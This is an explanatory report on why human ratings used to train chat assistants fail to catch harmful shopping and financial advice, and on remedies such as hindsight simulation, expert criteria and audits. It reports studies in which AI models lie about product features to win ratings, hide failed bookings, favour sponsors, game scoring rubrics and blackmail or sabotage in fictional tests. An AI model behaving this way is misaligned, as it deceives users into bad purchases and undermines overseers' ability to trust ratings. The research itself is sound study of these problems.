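Ratings of answers that contain advertising could also become training data. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 18,576 judgments on where to put an ad in a chatbot's answer. They took 258 conversations and inserted the same ad in four positions, with and without a label saying it was sponsored. People then compared two positions at a time.

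The table shows how strongly people preferred each position overall. The scores in each column add up to 1, so 0.25 means no preference for or against a position.

| Position of the ad | Without a label | With a label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Early in the answer | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Late in the answer | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After the answer | 0.28 | 0.36 |

People preferred unlabeled ads inside the answer, where they blend in, and labeled ads at the end. If a developer used these preferences as ratings, the ratings would favor putting unlabeled ads inside answers. That might not sell more products, since people said they would be more likely to click an unlabeled ad after the answer than one placed late within it.

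Ai and colleagues also showed that a small model can learn these preferences. Before training, it correctly predicted 37% of the judgments on unlabeled ads. After training on other conversations from the same data, it correctly predicted 56%, more than any of eight leading models without that training. Those eight were unreliable graders, and even the most consistent one changed its verdict about a quarter of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

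The researchers used the trained model only to predict preferences, not to train an assistant. They also did not ask people to choose between labeled and unlabeled versions of the same ad, or vary whether the product was a good deal. The judgments therefore show how people want an ad presented, but not whether they can tell a bad offer from a good one.

### Brand promotion that comes with better answers

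Raters might reward a promotion without liking it, because it appears in the better-written answer. To create this situation, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a model to write good answers that contained a particular bias and poor answers that did not. They then collected preferences between its answers and put it through RLHF.

Most of the experiments used a harmless bias toward including the word "AI" in answers, often where it was irrelevant. A language model, GPT-4.1, ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The trained model used the word in 19% of its answers before RLHF and in practically all of them afterward. DPO had the same effect. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 drafts raised the share from 20% to 60%.

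When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time, but the difference in quality outweighed this preference. Human raters showed a similar pattern. In a survey, they chose a biased answer over an unbiased one in 36% of the comparisons and did the reverse in 1%.

Hahm and colleagues then replaced the keyword with promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike. Choosing the best of several drafts made each promotion more common. They did not run full RLHF on the promotional models, so the near-100% figure applies only to the word "AI".

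When biased answers were only slightly better than unbiased ones, choosing from 16 drafts raised the share containing "AI" from 11% to 33%. When both kinds were equally good, the share did not rise. Reward models designed to resist misleading patterns did not solve the problem. Two of the three limited the bias during RLHF but lost much of the improvement in quality.

Hahm and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether such a link arises in ordinary training. It could plausibly arise with famous brands, because a model has read more about them and may write fuller, more confident answers when it recommends one. Raters would then reward the familiar brand along with the better writing, even if they had no preference for the brand and a cheaper product was just as good.

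### Can honesty carry over to what raters cannot see?

These arguments all consider what a rating rewards in a particular answer, but training on one question can also change a model's answers to others. The calculation in which an assistant keeps recommending the warranty at the same rate assumes that training on other questions doesn't affect that advice. In a real assistant, the same network answers questions about a dishwasher's width, which raters can check, and about a warranty's value, which they usually can't. If training on the checkable questions makes the model honest in general, its warranty advice could improve even if no rating penalizes the harm.

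An assistant that is always honest and one that is honest only when a rater could catch it being dishonest will give the same answers to checkable questions and earn the same rewards. Training on ratings could therefore produce either one. Which it produces depends on how the model generalizes, so we need experiments to find out.

The most encouraging results come from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older Claude models in fictional situations where the model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They compared different kinds of additional training. The data sizes are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

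| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size | Misbehavior in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of good behavior in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same situations, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | 3% |
| More examples of that kind | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 0% |

The advice examples were very different from the test because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to talk it through. Yet training on them worked at least as well as training on much larger sets of examples that resembled the test, and the resulting model also did best on a broader audit of its behavior. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can carry over to new situations better than showing it the right action.

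This supports the possibility of general honesty, but it does not show that ratings can produce it, because the good answers came from Claude, which rewrote them to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behavior. Without that rewriting step, misbehavior in the last row of the table would have risen to 19%. When the researchers instead used their RLHF reward model to select examples of good behavior, the results were worse than the 15% in the second row. They believe the reward model was bad at judging what to do in these situations.

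Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a less optimistic view from the same company. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that training on situations like the test improved the test score without improving results on separate audits. The two accounts disagree mainly about how reliable the broader kind of training is. Lindsey describes experience across a research program, while the earlier paper reports particular experiments that worked.

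Results from elsewhere are mixed too. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems before its final training. The choice of documents made no substantial difference in realistic chat and agent tests. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that the same later training could produce different values, depending on which documents about its intended behavior a model was trained on first. Two companies might therefore train on identical ratings and get assistants that handle uncheckable questions differently.

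Bad habits can carry over too. In the experiments with simulated users, Williams and colleagues found that harmful behavior learned in one setting often appeared in others. A model that learns to hide failed bookings could also give worse advice about warranties, just as learning to be honest about dishwasher widths might improve that advice.

Honesty may also carry over poorly to consumer advice. Whether to blackmail someone is obviously a moral choice, but a question about a washing machine looks routine, and a model may not connect it with anything it learned about ethics. A model can also be honest in one way but not another. In the sponsorship tests, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best record on recommendations but rarely disclosed a sponsor.

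Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal which lesson it has learned. The models that Williams and colleagues trained usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. Lindsey reports that a recent Claude model is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

Neither Lindsey nor Kutasov and colleagues tested whether this kind of training makes an assistant recommend fewer overpriced products or disclose more commissions. To test this directly, researchers could train one copy of a model to be honest only on questions whose answers raters can check, such as whether a dishwasher fits a gap. They could then compare its advice on warranties, repair quotes and sponsored flights with the advice of a copy without that training, using prices and failure rates that no rater had seen.

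## Rating advice after the outcome is known

The guest who booked a quiet hotel and found a bar underneath would have rated the advice differently the next morning. Ratings made after the outcome can catch harms that raters miss when they receive the advice. But a developer who relied on real outcomes would have to let people make bad purchases first, and might wait years for some of the results. Liang, Hu and colleagues suggest simulating the outcome instead in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). A *hindsight rating* is one that a rater gives after seeing the real or simulated outcome.

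### Moving the rating to the end

The method changes how a developer collects feedback and leaves the rest of training as it was:

1. The assistant advises a user who needs something in particular, such as a television with 8K resolution.
2. The user, played by a person or a language model, buys something or leaves.
3. A simulator works out what follows from that decision. It uses the facts of the situation and ignores the assistant's description of them, so a 4K television arrives as a 4K television whatever the assistant called it.
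4. The rater sees the outcome and then judges the advice.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two values a rater might be judging. The *foresight value* of advice is the benefit the user expects from it, averaged over the futures the user imagines. The *hindsight value* is the benefit the user has received so far. An assistant can raise the foresight value by giving better advice or by making the user more hopeful, and false hope is often easier to produce than better advice.

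Suppose a shop has only 4K televisions. A suitable set is worth 1 to the user, an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the assistant claims that one set has 8K, the user expects a benefit of 1. If it admits that none does, the user expects 0, so immediate ratings favor the lie. In hindsight, the lie is worth −1 and the honest answer 0. The assistant can still influence what the user buys, but it gains nothing from making a bad purchase sound good. Hindsight rating works only if the simulator ignores the assistant's claims. If the simulator treated them as true, it would deliver an 8K television, and the lie would earn 1 again.

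Liang and colleagues also prove that a longer simulation brings hindsight ratings closer to those of someone who has seen everything that will ever follow. When a rater compares two outcomes, the remaining error is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

Here N is the number of steps simulated after the conversation, and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error is at most 9 with no simulated steps, 3.1 with 10, and 0.05 with 50.

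The proof assumes that users accurately estimate every reward they have received so far. This assumption is reasonable when the harm is a noisy hotel, but not when it is an unnecessary strut, which the driver will not notice however long the simulation runs.

### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots for an online shop. In each scenario the shop offers three versions of a product. The chatbot knows their features, but the customer sees at most the prices. The customer has one absolute requirement, and in some scenarios also wants the lowest price. The researchers score the result by its *true utility*:

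- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the item lacks the required feature
- 1 if the item has the feature and the customer has no preference about price
- the price of the cheapest item with the feature, divided by the price paid, if the customer wants the lowest price

A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and supplied the ratings. It compared the service at two stores that carried the same three items, either right after the conversations or in hindsight. *Partial hindsight* showed the rater whether the purchased item met the requirement, while *oracle hindsight* gave it all the outcome information.

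The table shows the simulated results for three training methods. PPO uses a separate reward model, while DPO and SimPO do not. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

| Method | Satisfaction, immediate ratings | Utility, immediate ratings | Satisfaction, partial hindsight | Utility, partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| SimPO | 0.94 | −0.49 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

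When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but would have been better off buying nothing. In one scenario, the shop had three 4K televisions and the customer needed 8K. This chatbot said two of them had 8K, and the customer bought one for $1,021. After training with partial hindsight, the chatbot said none did, and the customer left.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people and assigned them to 10 scenarios. Half talked to each kind of chatbot. Participants asked about the required feature or the price, received replies the chatbot had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. Everyone rated the service before buyers learned whether the item met the requirement, and again afterward. Buyers could then keep or return the item, and their choices determined the regret rate.

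| Chatbot's training | Immediate rating (1–5) | Hindsight rating (1–5) | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings (RLHF) | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight (RLHS) | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, although the first made false claims in 80% of the scenarios and the second in none. Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between immediate ratings and true utility for the first chatbot.

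The gap in outcomes is large, but participants spent no money of their own, and the "outcome" was a message on a screen. With ten scenarios, the study is better evidence of how people react to a revealed lie than of the range of things people buy. The AI rater seems to have been a fair substitute for people in this setting. In a separate check on ten scenarios, its preference matched the majority of 30 participants every time, and its purchases matched theirs 95% of the time.

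Training on shopping alone also affected honesty elsewhere. Models trained with partial hindsight improved on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that people often answer wrongly, while those trained on immediate ratings got worse. The July 2026 version of *RLHS* also covers restaurant recommendations and online course advice, and adds two more benchmarks on which the hindsight models did better. This is some evidence that honesty can carry over from one kind of question to another, although the benchmarks do not measure whether a model steers people to overpriced products.

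### The dishwasher that cost $180 too much

Buyers in the human study never learned whether a cheaper item in the shop would also have met their requirement. In an example from an appendix to *RLHS*, two of three dishwashers had adjustable racks, one at $950 and one at $770, and the chatbot trained with partial hindsight sold the customer the $950 machine. Liang and colleagues explain that partial hindsight includes no observations of the other items. Their price formula scores the purchase at 770/950, or 0.81, but a buyer who learns only that the racks are adjustable has no reason to give the chatbot a lower rating.

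A larger overpayment would be just as hard to notice. Suppose a customer wants the cheapest 8K television, and the shop has one for $700, another for $1,400 and a 4K set for $500. Whichever set the assistant recommends, it says that set is the cheapest one with 8K, and the customer believes it.

| Television sold | True utility | Value as it looks at once | After learning whether it has 8K | After also learning what the others offer |
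|---|---|---|---|---|
| $700, has 8K | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $1,400, has 8K | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $500, lacks 8K | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

A rater who sees the outcome learns that the claim about resolution was false, which the buyer would have discovered at home anyway. The rater doesn't notice the extra $700 until they see the alternative. In economists' terms, hindsight helps raters detect the harms of experience goods but not those of credence goods, unless the simulation also shows what would have happened under different advice.

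Comparing two answers can reveal the alternative by chance, but only if the answers differ. If the customer buys the $1,400 set after one answer and the $700 set after the other, and the rater learns that both have 8K, the overpayment is obvious. If the assistant recommends the expensive set 90% of the time, only 18% of random pairs include both recommendations. If it always recommends the expensive set, no pairs do.

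Hindsight can still indirectly help customers pay less. In another scenario, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that a $1,010 television was 8K, although its resolution was unspecified. The hindsight chatbot correctly named a $1,438 set as the cheapest one that qualified. Once a chatbot is truthful about features, a customer who can see the prices can find the cheapest set that meets their needs.

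The customers who bought nothing received no further information. If an assistant wrongly says no television has 8K, the customer gets a utility of 0 and has no way to discover the mistake. The assistant that learned to talk travelers out of their trips would also go unpenalized under this form of hindsight.

### What the simulator has to know

Software agents can sometimes go back and try a different action. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) describes a diagnostic test in which one agent acts, the researchers restore the environment to its earlier state, and a second agent that has seen the result takes its own action. The paper's training method instead uses feedback on the action the agent took, which does not specify a better one. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same limit in a simulated web shop. When an agent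 looking for a navy shirt opens a product page, the training system rescores that step with the page in view. The page can show that the shirt is the wrong color, but it may not show a cheaper navy shirt elsewhere.

A garage cannot refit the old strut and try tightening the bolt instead. A simulator could run both repairs, but only if someone first supplied the true cause of the rattle. A rater who knew that cause could judge the advice without the simulator.

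For some products, seeing the outcome is enough to judge the advice, because the user can work out what would have happened otherwise. Someone whose washing machine never broke knows that they would be £60 better off without the warranty. Suppose each rater sees one outcome, simulated at the true failure rate of 2%. Nearly all of them see £60 wasted, and a few see a net saving of £90. With the same reassuring pitch and the same β as before, they pick the bad advice about 8% of the time, close to the 7% for raters who know the failure rate. If the simulator instead uses the raters' mistaken failure rate of 40%, they pick it 43% of the time, so the simulation removes much less of the problem.

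Developers who use a language model as the simulator depend on its training data. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a model to generate chains of events that might follow from a piece of advice and estimate how likely and severe each would be. The model then described how the affected groups would react, and the assistant revised its answer. On 100 prompts with indirect harms, the method improved results by more than 20%. A model trained on news and books may well predict that a borrower will struggle with a payday loan, but it cannot infer what one garage charges for a strut or that an airline paid for a recommendation.

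Simulated users can be wrong too. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) points out that a description of a user may look reasonable but omit details needed to reproduce that person's behavior. Its method compares simulated conversations with real ones and revises the description to reduce the differences. This can correct a simulated shopper who complains too little, but even an accurate simulation would miss the losses that real shoppers don't notice.

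Developers who replay real events don't have to invent the outcome. *ReLiveGym* (2026) tests agents on weeks of recorded events and, after each simulated day, can add the settled outcomes of the agents' earlier commitments to a memory. A developer could replay a month of shop prices in the same way. If the record covered every shop, it would also show what the user could have paid elsewhere.

### Returns, complaints and late surveys

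Companies already collect some evidence of real outcomes, though each kind has gaps.

| Signal | When it arrives | Harm it can reveal | Harm it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Days or weeks | Wrong size, missing feature, too much noise | Overpricing; bad repairs and trips, which nobody can send back |
| Complaint | Once the user notices a problem | Failed booking, unexpected fee | Anything the user doesn't notice or bother to report |
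| Follow-up survey | When the company asks | Discomfort, early faults | Later faults, cheaper alternatives, people who don't reply |
| Refused insurance claim | Possibly years later | An exclusion in the policy | The same exclusion for customers who never claim |

The slower signals, such as returns, may arrive after the company has replaced the assistant that gave the advice. They are also hard to trace to a particular answer, since people return televisions when they change their minds as well as when the advice was wrong. The book buyers who learned about sponsorship before deciding whether to keep their book still did not learn which book they would otherwise have chosen.

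Late surveys reach only some of the people affected. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for company, limited its second survey to participants who had agreed to further contact. By then, 108 had stopped using chatbots and 331 had continued. A company that surveyed only its active users would have missed the 108, who may have had the most to say about what went wrong.

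When software can check the result of advice, developers can train on that result instead of a rater's judgment. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) does this for an AI that advises other AI agents on tasks such as web research. One agent benefited most from suggestions about what to search for, and another from being told to answer with the evidence it had. A completed booking could also serve as a checkable result, though it would not show whether the price was fair.

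The best evidence from real users concerns personal advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations and a separate set of conversations that users had rated. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions received more thumbs up than the baseline. Ratings were lower when users showed signs of regret after acting, for instance after sending a message the assistant had written for them, but not when users appeared to have adopted a false belief without realizing it. The data are observational and do not cover purchases, but the pattern is what the television example would predict.

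## Giving raters the missing information

A rater who knows that only 2% of washing machines fail during the warranty period can judge advice about the warranty without waiting to see whether a machine breaks. Developers can therefore give raters facts before the rating instead of showing them the outcome afterward. An *informed rater* has the facts needed to judge the advice, such as market prices, failure rates or commissions. Informed raters can penalize even harms that a user would never discover, as long as somebody knows and can supply the facts.

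### Five ways to inform a rater

| Method | What goes in | What the rater can then penalize | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | The experience of a mechanic, broker or physician | An unlikely diagnosis, an unsuitable policy | Facts of the particular case, such as whether the old strut was sound |
| Fact sheet | Market prices, failure rates, typical fees | Overpriced products, poor-value warranties | Anything missing from the sheet |
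| Commission disclosure | Which sellers pay the operator, and how much | An unmentioned sponsor, one-sided praise | Whether the sponsored product is a bad deal |
| Written scoring criteria | A list of things a good answer includes or avoids | Any fault on the list | Any fault the list's author did not foresee |
| AI grader with search | Web pages that the grader opens | Invented prices, cheaper offers that it finds | Private contracts, local quotes, the state of the user's car |

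Developers can combine these methods. An expert might write scoring criteria, for example, and an AI grader might apply them to thousands of answers.

As the fund experiment suggests, telling raters about commissions may do little on its own, because they still have to work out which product is better.

The reward model needs the facts as well. Suppose informed raters approve of a warranty on an unreliable machine and reject one on a reliable machine. A reward model that isn't given the failure rates can learn only the raters' average opinion of warranties.

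### Physician-written criteria in HealthBench

Medical advice raises the same problem as car repairs because patients often cannot tell whether they needed a treatment. The most developed attempt to inform graders of medical advice is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries helped develop it.

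For each conversation, physicians list what a good reply should include or avoid. They give each item points, with negative points for things to avoid. An AI grader checks the reply against each item, and the score is the reply's total points divided by the most it could earn.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used these criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. Of the 41,180 criteria, 28,962 described content to include and 12,218 described content to avoid. GPT-4.1 did the grading and judged each criterion in a separate request.

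The criteria contain the physicians' knowledge, so the grader needs less of its own. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a user who wrote, "My baby has a fever." One model replied with almost 11,000 characters. A worried parent might like such a thorough answer, but it failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the reply should not bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

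Experts sometimes disagree even when they have written criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments of whether a reply met a criterion and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but no higher when the medical question had no settled answer. Missing context still explained only about 3% of the variation, and most of the rest remained unexplained.

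An expert needs the facts of the case as well as general knowledge. A mechanic, for example, would struggle to judge a repair quote without knowing the city or the model of car.

*GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench because its physicians wrote and weighted the criteria by hand without stating the evidence behind them. *GAPS* instead derives its criteria from clinical guidelines. Market prices could serve as a similar reference for shopping advice, but they change much more often than guidelines.

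### Criteria for shopping and personal finance

The closest counterpart in shopping is *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), a set of 400 tasks in shopping, food, gaming and DIY. Personal shoppers, stylists and magazine editors helped write the shopping criteria. If an answer says a laptop costs less than the user's limit, an AI grader checks the claim against web pages. The answer gains a point if a page supports the price and loses one if the price is invented. On criteria about prices, the best of ten models from 2025 scored 23%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored −28%.

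ACE's grader catches false prices, which shoppers would often discover at checkout anyway, but it is less suited to finding bad deals. In a published example, a user wants two gaming laptops for at most 800 Canadian dollars. The nine criteria cover the budget, the specifications and the purchase links, but not whether another shop sells the same laptops for less. The grader opens only pages that the assistant linked to or used in its search, so a $790 laptop would pass even if a shop outside those pages sold it for $650. ACE does include 15 bargain-hunting tasks, though, which test how well models reason about value.

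OpenAI's LifeVal includes personal finance among its 169 everyday tasks. The people who wrote its criteria had done the task several times themselves and lived with the results for over a year. They can therefore rate with some hindsight, since they may know which cheap moving company turned up late. But someone who has overpaid for insurance for a year may still not know it. On a sample of 30 tasks, an AI grader gave nearly the same average score as people (84.2% against 83.6%), so it seems to apply the criteria much as people would. That comparison does not test whether the criteria include the right facts.

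*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) includes 600 finance questions written by qualified professionals, about a quarter of them from the viewpoint of a non-expert. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, so a dangerous recommendation can lose a response as many points as an essential fact gains it. However, the questions are meant to be answerable by reasoning alone, so they can test whether a model understands fees but are not designed to test whether it finds today's best savings rate.

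Criteria written by AI would be cheaper, but they can lack the figure that matters. For example, a criterion that requires the assistant to discuss the price of a repair is not much use without the going rate. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) compares automatically written criteria with those of finance experts. Its method matched 41–81% of the experts' criteria, depending on the benchmark, when the expected value also had to match. Two rival methods covered more of the experts' criteria when the values did not have to match, but one of them agreed least with the experts' scoring.

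### When easy points make up for a missing warning

Developers also use such criteria as the reward in training, where adding up the points lets an answer make up for a missing warning with easier items. Suppose the criteria for the washing-machine question give 10 points for warning that the warranty costs far more than it is likely to pay out, and 2 points for each of five easier items, such as explaining how to make a claim. A long answer with all five items but no warning scores 10 out of 20, the same as a short answer that gives only the warning.

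*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that training a small medical model on summed criteria raised its HealthBench score on case-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the training did not use, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Grouping the same training criteria, so that an answer earned a group's points only by meeting every item in it, recovered a third of the loss. A fuller version of the method reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The scoring was done by AI judges, not clinicians.

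ACE deals with the problem by making the most important criteria *hurdles*. An answer that misses one scores zero for the whole task. If the warranty warning were a hurdle, the long answer would score zero and the short one would keep its 10 points.

Criteria also tend to reward adding content. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on sets of criteria that gave about 90% of their weight to including something and only 9% to checking for errors or unwanted content. HealthBench is more balanced, at 76% and 22.5%. When they trained a model on medical criteria with a strong grader, AI judges that saw the criteria preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts, but the same kind of judges preferred the original on 78% when they did not see the criteria. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and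 much wordier.

Consumer advice probably has the same imbalance, because it is easier to list a dishwasher's features than all the reasons not to buy it.

### Why pooling wastes informed ratings

Informed ratings are expensive, so a developer will usually have few of them. In the warranty example, the good advice won most comparisons only once about 10% of raters knew the failure rate. If one rating in 100 is informed, the bad advice still wins 54.5% of comparisons, compared with 55.0% when none are, and the gap between its fitted reward and that of the good advice shrinks only from £4.00 to £3.61.

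The developer can count each informed rating w times. If f is the informed share of ratings, the win rate that the reward model fits becomes

[w × f × 7% + (1 − f) × 55%] / [w × f + (1 − f)]

With f at 1% and w at 100, the bad advice wins 31% of the weighted comparisons, and its reward is about £16 below the good advice's. This reverses the ranking, but the true gap is £53.

A separate reward model fitted only to the informed ratings would recover the whole £53, and it might not need many of them. With only ten comparisons, informed raters would almost certainly favor the good advice overall, but uninformed raters would almost certainly favor the bad advice even with 10,000.

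Ordinary raters' scores are still useful for what those raters can judge. A developer could ask them whether an answer is clear and reassuring, which is worth £4 here, and ask informed raters only about the deal, which loses £57. The combined score is −£53. The developer could also require a minimum score from the informed raters, so that reassurance can't make up for a bad deal.

### A few good labels or many cheap ones

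In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a fixed budget between good and cheap labels. They used language tasks with two possible answers. The good labels were the known right answers, and the cheap ones came from a small, error-prone model. They assumed that a good label cost $1 and a cheap one $0.10. They trained a larger model on the cheap labels first, then on the good ones.

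| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Buying only cheap labels worked best on a small budget, buying only good labels worked best on a large one, and mixing the two worked best in between.

The cheap labels helped because they were right more often than chance. On the warranty question, uninformed raters pick the right answer only 45% of the time, so collecting more of their ratings would not help. They do much better at judging whether a dishwasher fits a gap. A developer should therefore first identify the questions where ordinary raters lack the facts, and spend the expert budget on those.

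It is hard to find those questions automatically. Mallen and Belrose tried buying good labels for the examples the model was least sure about after its first round of training, which helped slightly at some budgets. This method would probably pick out the warranty question when raters split 55 to 45. But if raters chose the bad advice 88% of the time, as they do in the version with more careful raters, the model would be confident in that advice and the expert would never see the question.

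Capable models may need few good labels for things they already know. On one test, GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with ten labels. A few labels might therefore be enough for typical failure rates, which may appear in a model's training data, but that data won't include what a local garage charges this week.

### Correcting for what raters believe

A developer who cannot inform the raters might correct their ratings afterward. Lang and Forré propose this in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They assume that people value an outcome by its features, such as money saved or peace of mind:

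true value = sum of (actual amount of each feature × value per unit)

rating = sum of (amount the rater believes is there × value per unit)

If the developer knows both the amounts raters perceive and the true amounts, it can use the ratings to work out how much raters value each unit, and then calculate an answer's true value. Suppose raters score a reassuring answer that recommends the warranty at +£4. They believe the warranty costs them nothing on average, so the £4 must be the value of the reassurance. They score another answer, which recommends paying £20 too much for a machine, at −£20. They can see this loss, so each pound lost counts as −£1. The warranty really loses £57, so the first answer's true value is −£57 + £4 = −£53, which is the score informed raters would give.

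The second answer is essential because the first does not show how much raters care about money. In general, raters' beliefs must vary enough across the answers they see to reveal the value of every feature that matters.

The method requires the developer to know which features raters care about, how much of each an answer provides, and how much raters think it provides. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has a full list of the features. They show that a broader model can replace the exact one if it can represent every combination of values and ratings the exact one allows, and the ratings still determine the true values. They suggest building such a model from a large AI model's internal representations, but the paper is theoretical and does not test this.

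A developer who knows the warranty loses £57 could just tell the raters. The correction would be more useful for ratings a company has already collected.

### Asking for a comparison table

Users can also get an assistant to set out the facts. In May 2026, *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the sponsored-flight test on ten models whose weights anyone can download and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The researchers added one of four short requests to the user's message, and each model answered 100 times with each request. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

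| Added to the user's message | Ten downloadable models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

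The last request, about thirty tokens long, cut the rate to 1% or less in eleven of the twelve models and to 8% in the other. Part of the effect may come from telling the model to pick the cheapest flight, since that instruction worked almost as well without a table.

The starting rate is uncertain. Three AI judges read the same replies from the ten downloadable models and put the rate at 47%, 65% and 71%. Their estimates were much closer after the table request, when all three were below 2%.

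Harmful products were an exception. When the researchers repeated the payday-loan test, the two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the other models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers did not try the table request in this test, and they doubt that comparison shopping would protect someone in financial distress. A table of lenders might also leave out the option of not taking a payday loan.

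Asking for a neutral table protects only people who know to ask, and someone who does not suspect a sponsor has little reason to. The test also gave the assistant both flights, whereas a real assistant's search may miss a cheaper flight and so leave it out of the table. A developer could still show raters a table of independently collected prices beside every answer, so that raters would not have to think to ask for one.

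### Who chooses the facts

The people who know a market best often earn their living in it. An insurance broker knows which exclusions matter, but may have spent years selling the policies with the highest commissions. Akyürek and colleagues had independent experts review the finance and law criteria, and the experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. This kind of review can catch one person's mistake but may miss a habit that the whole trade shares.

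AI graders earn no commission, but they may share the assistant's brand preferences. A grader that favors famous brands, as the models in the skincare experiment did, would reward an assistant for doing the same. A developer could test for this by swapping the brand names in an answer and grading it again. Graders can also be lenient toward models they helped train. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same model family as the training grader found a smaller drop in quality than an unrelated judge did.

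Fact sheets go out of date. ACE's designers expect to refresh and rerun their tests regularly because products and websites keep changing. Suppose the usual price of a dishwasher rises from $400 to $450, but the sheet still lists $400. A rater who trusts the sheet will mark down an assistant that correctly calls $450 a fair price.

Someone also has to decide which facts to collect before knowing what the assistant will learn to do. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add criteria during training by comparing the current model's answers with those of a reference model. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed criteria. But if both answers leave out a cheaper shop, comparing them will not produce a criterion about it.

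General criteria avoid some of this guesswork. *Health-SCORE* (2026) found that reusable health criteria worked about as well in training as criteria people wrote for each case, at a much lower cost. A reusable criterion for shopping might require the assistant to compare the price it quotes with at least one other seller's, but an assistant could meet it by choosing a seller that charges even more.

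## Audits against a known right answer

An *audit* gives an expert or an AI assistant cases with a known right answer and measures how far the advice departs from that answer. For example, an investigator could loosen a bolt on a good car and take it to a garage. Unlike the driver with the rattling car, who never learns whether the old strut was sound, the investigator would know exactly what repair the car needed.

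The auditor prepares a case, poses as an ordinary customer and records the advice. Having prepared the case, the auditor already knows the missing fact that an informed rater would have to find. The auditor repeats the visit with many experts, changing one detail at random, such as what the customer claims to know. Since everything else stays the same, any difference in the advice that is too large to be chance comes from that detail.

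### Undercover at the repair shop and the dentist

Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, bought 12 identical refurbished laptops and pushed the memory modules slightly out of their slots. This makes a laptop beep and show a black screen. The only repair needed is to push the modules back in, which requires no parts. Websites that interpret the beeps suggest a memory problem first and a faulty main board second, so a customer who looks up the beeps could settle on either.

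Each of the 119 shops, in five German cities, received an email from the laptop's supposed owner, and the researchers randomly varied what it said. Helpers who did not know which version a shop had received then dropped off the laptop. 117 of the shops provided a service.

| What the owner's email added | Average bill |
|---|---|
| Nothing | €38 |
| A correct guess that the memory was at fault | €45 |
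| Permission to spend up to €50 | €47 |
| A wrong guess that the main board was at fault | €85 |
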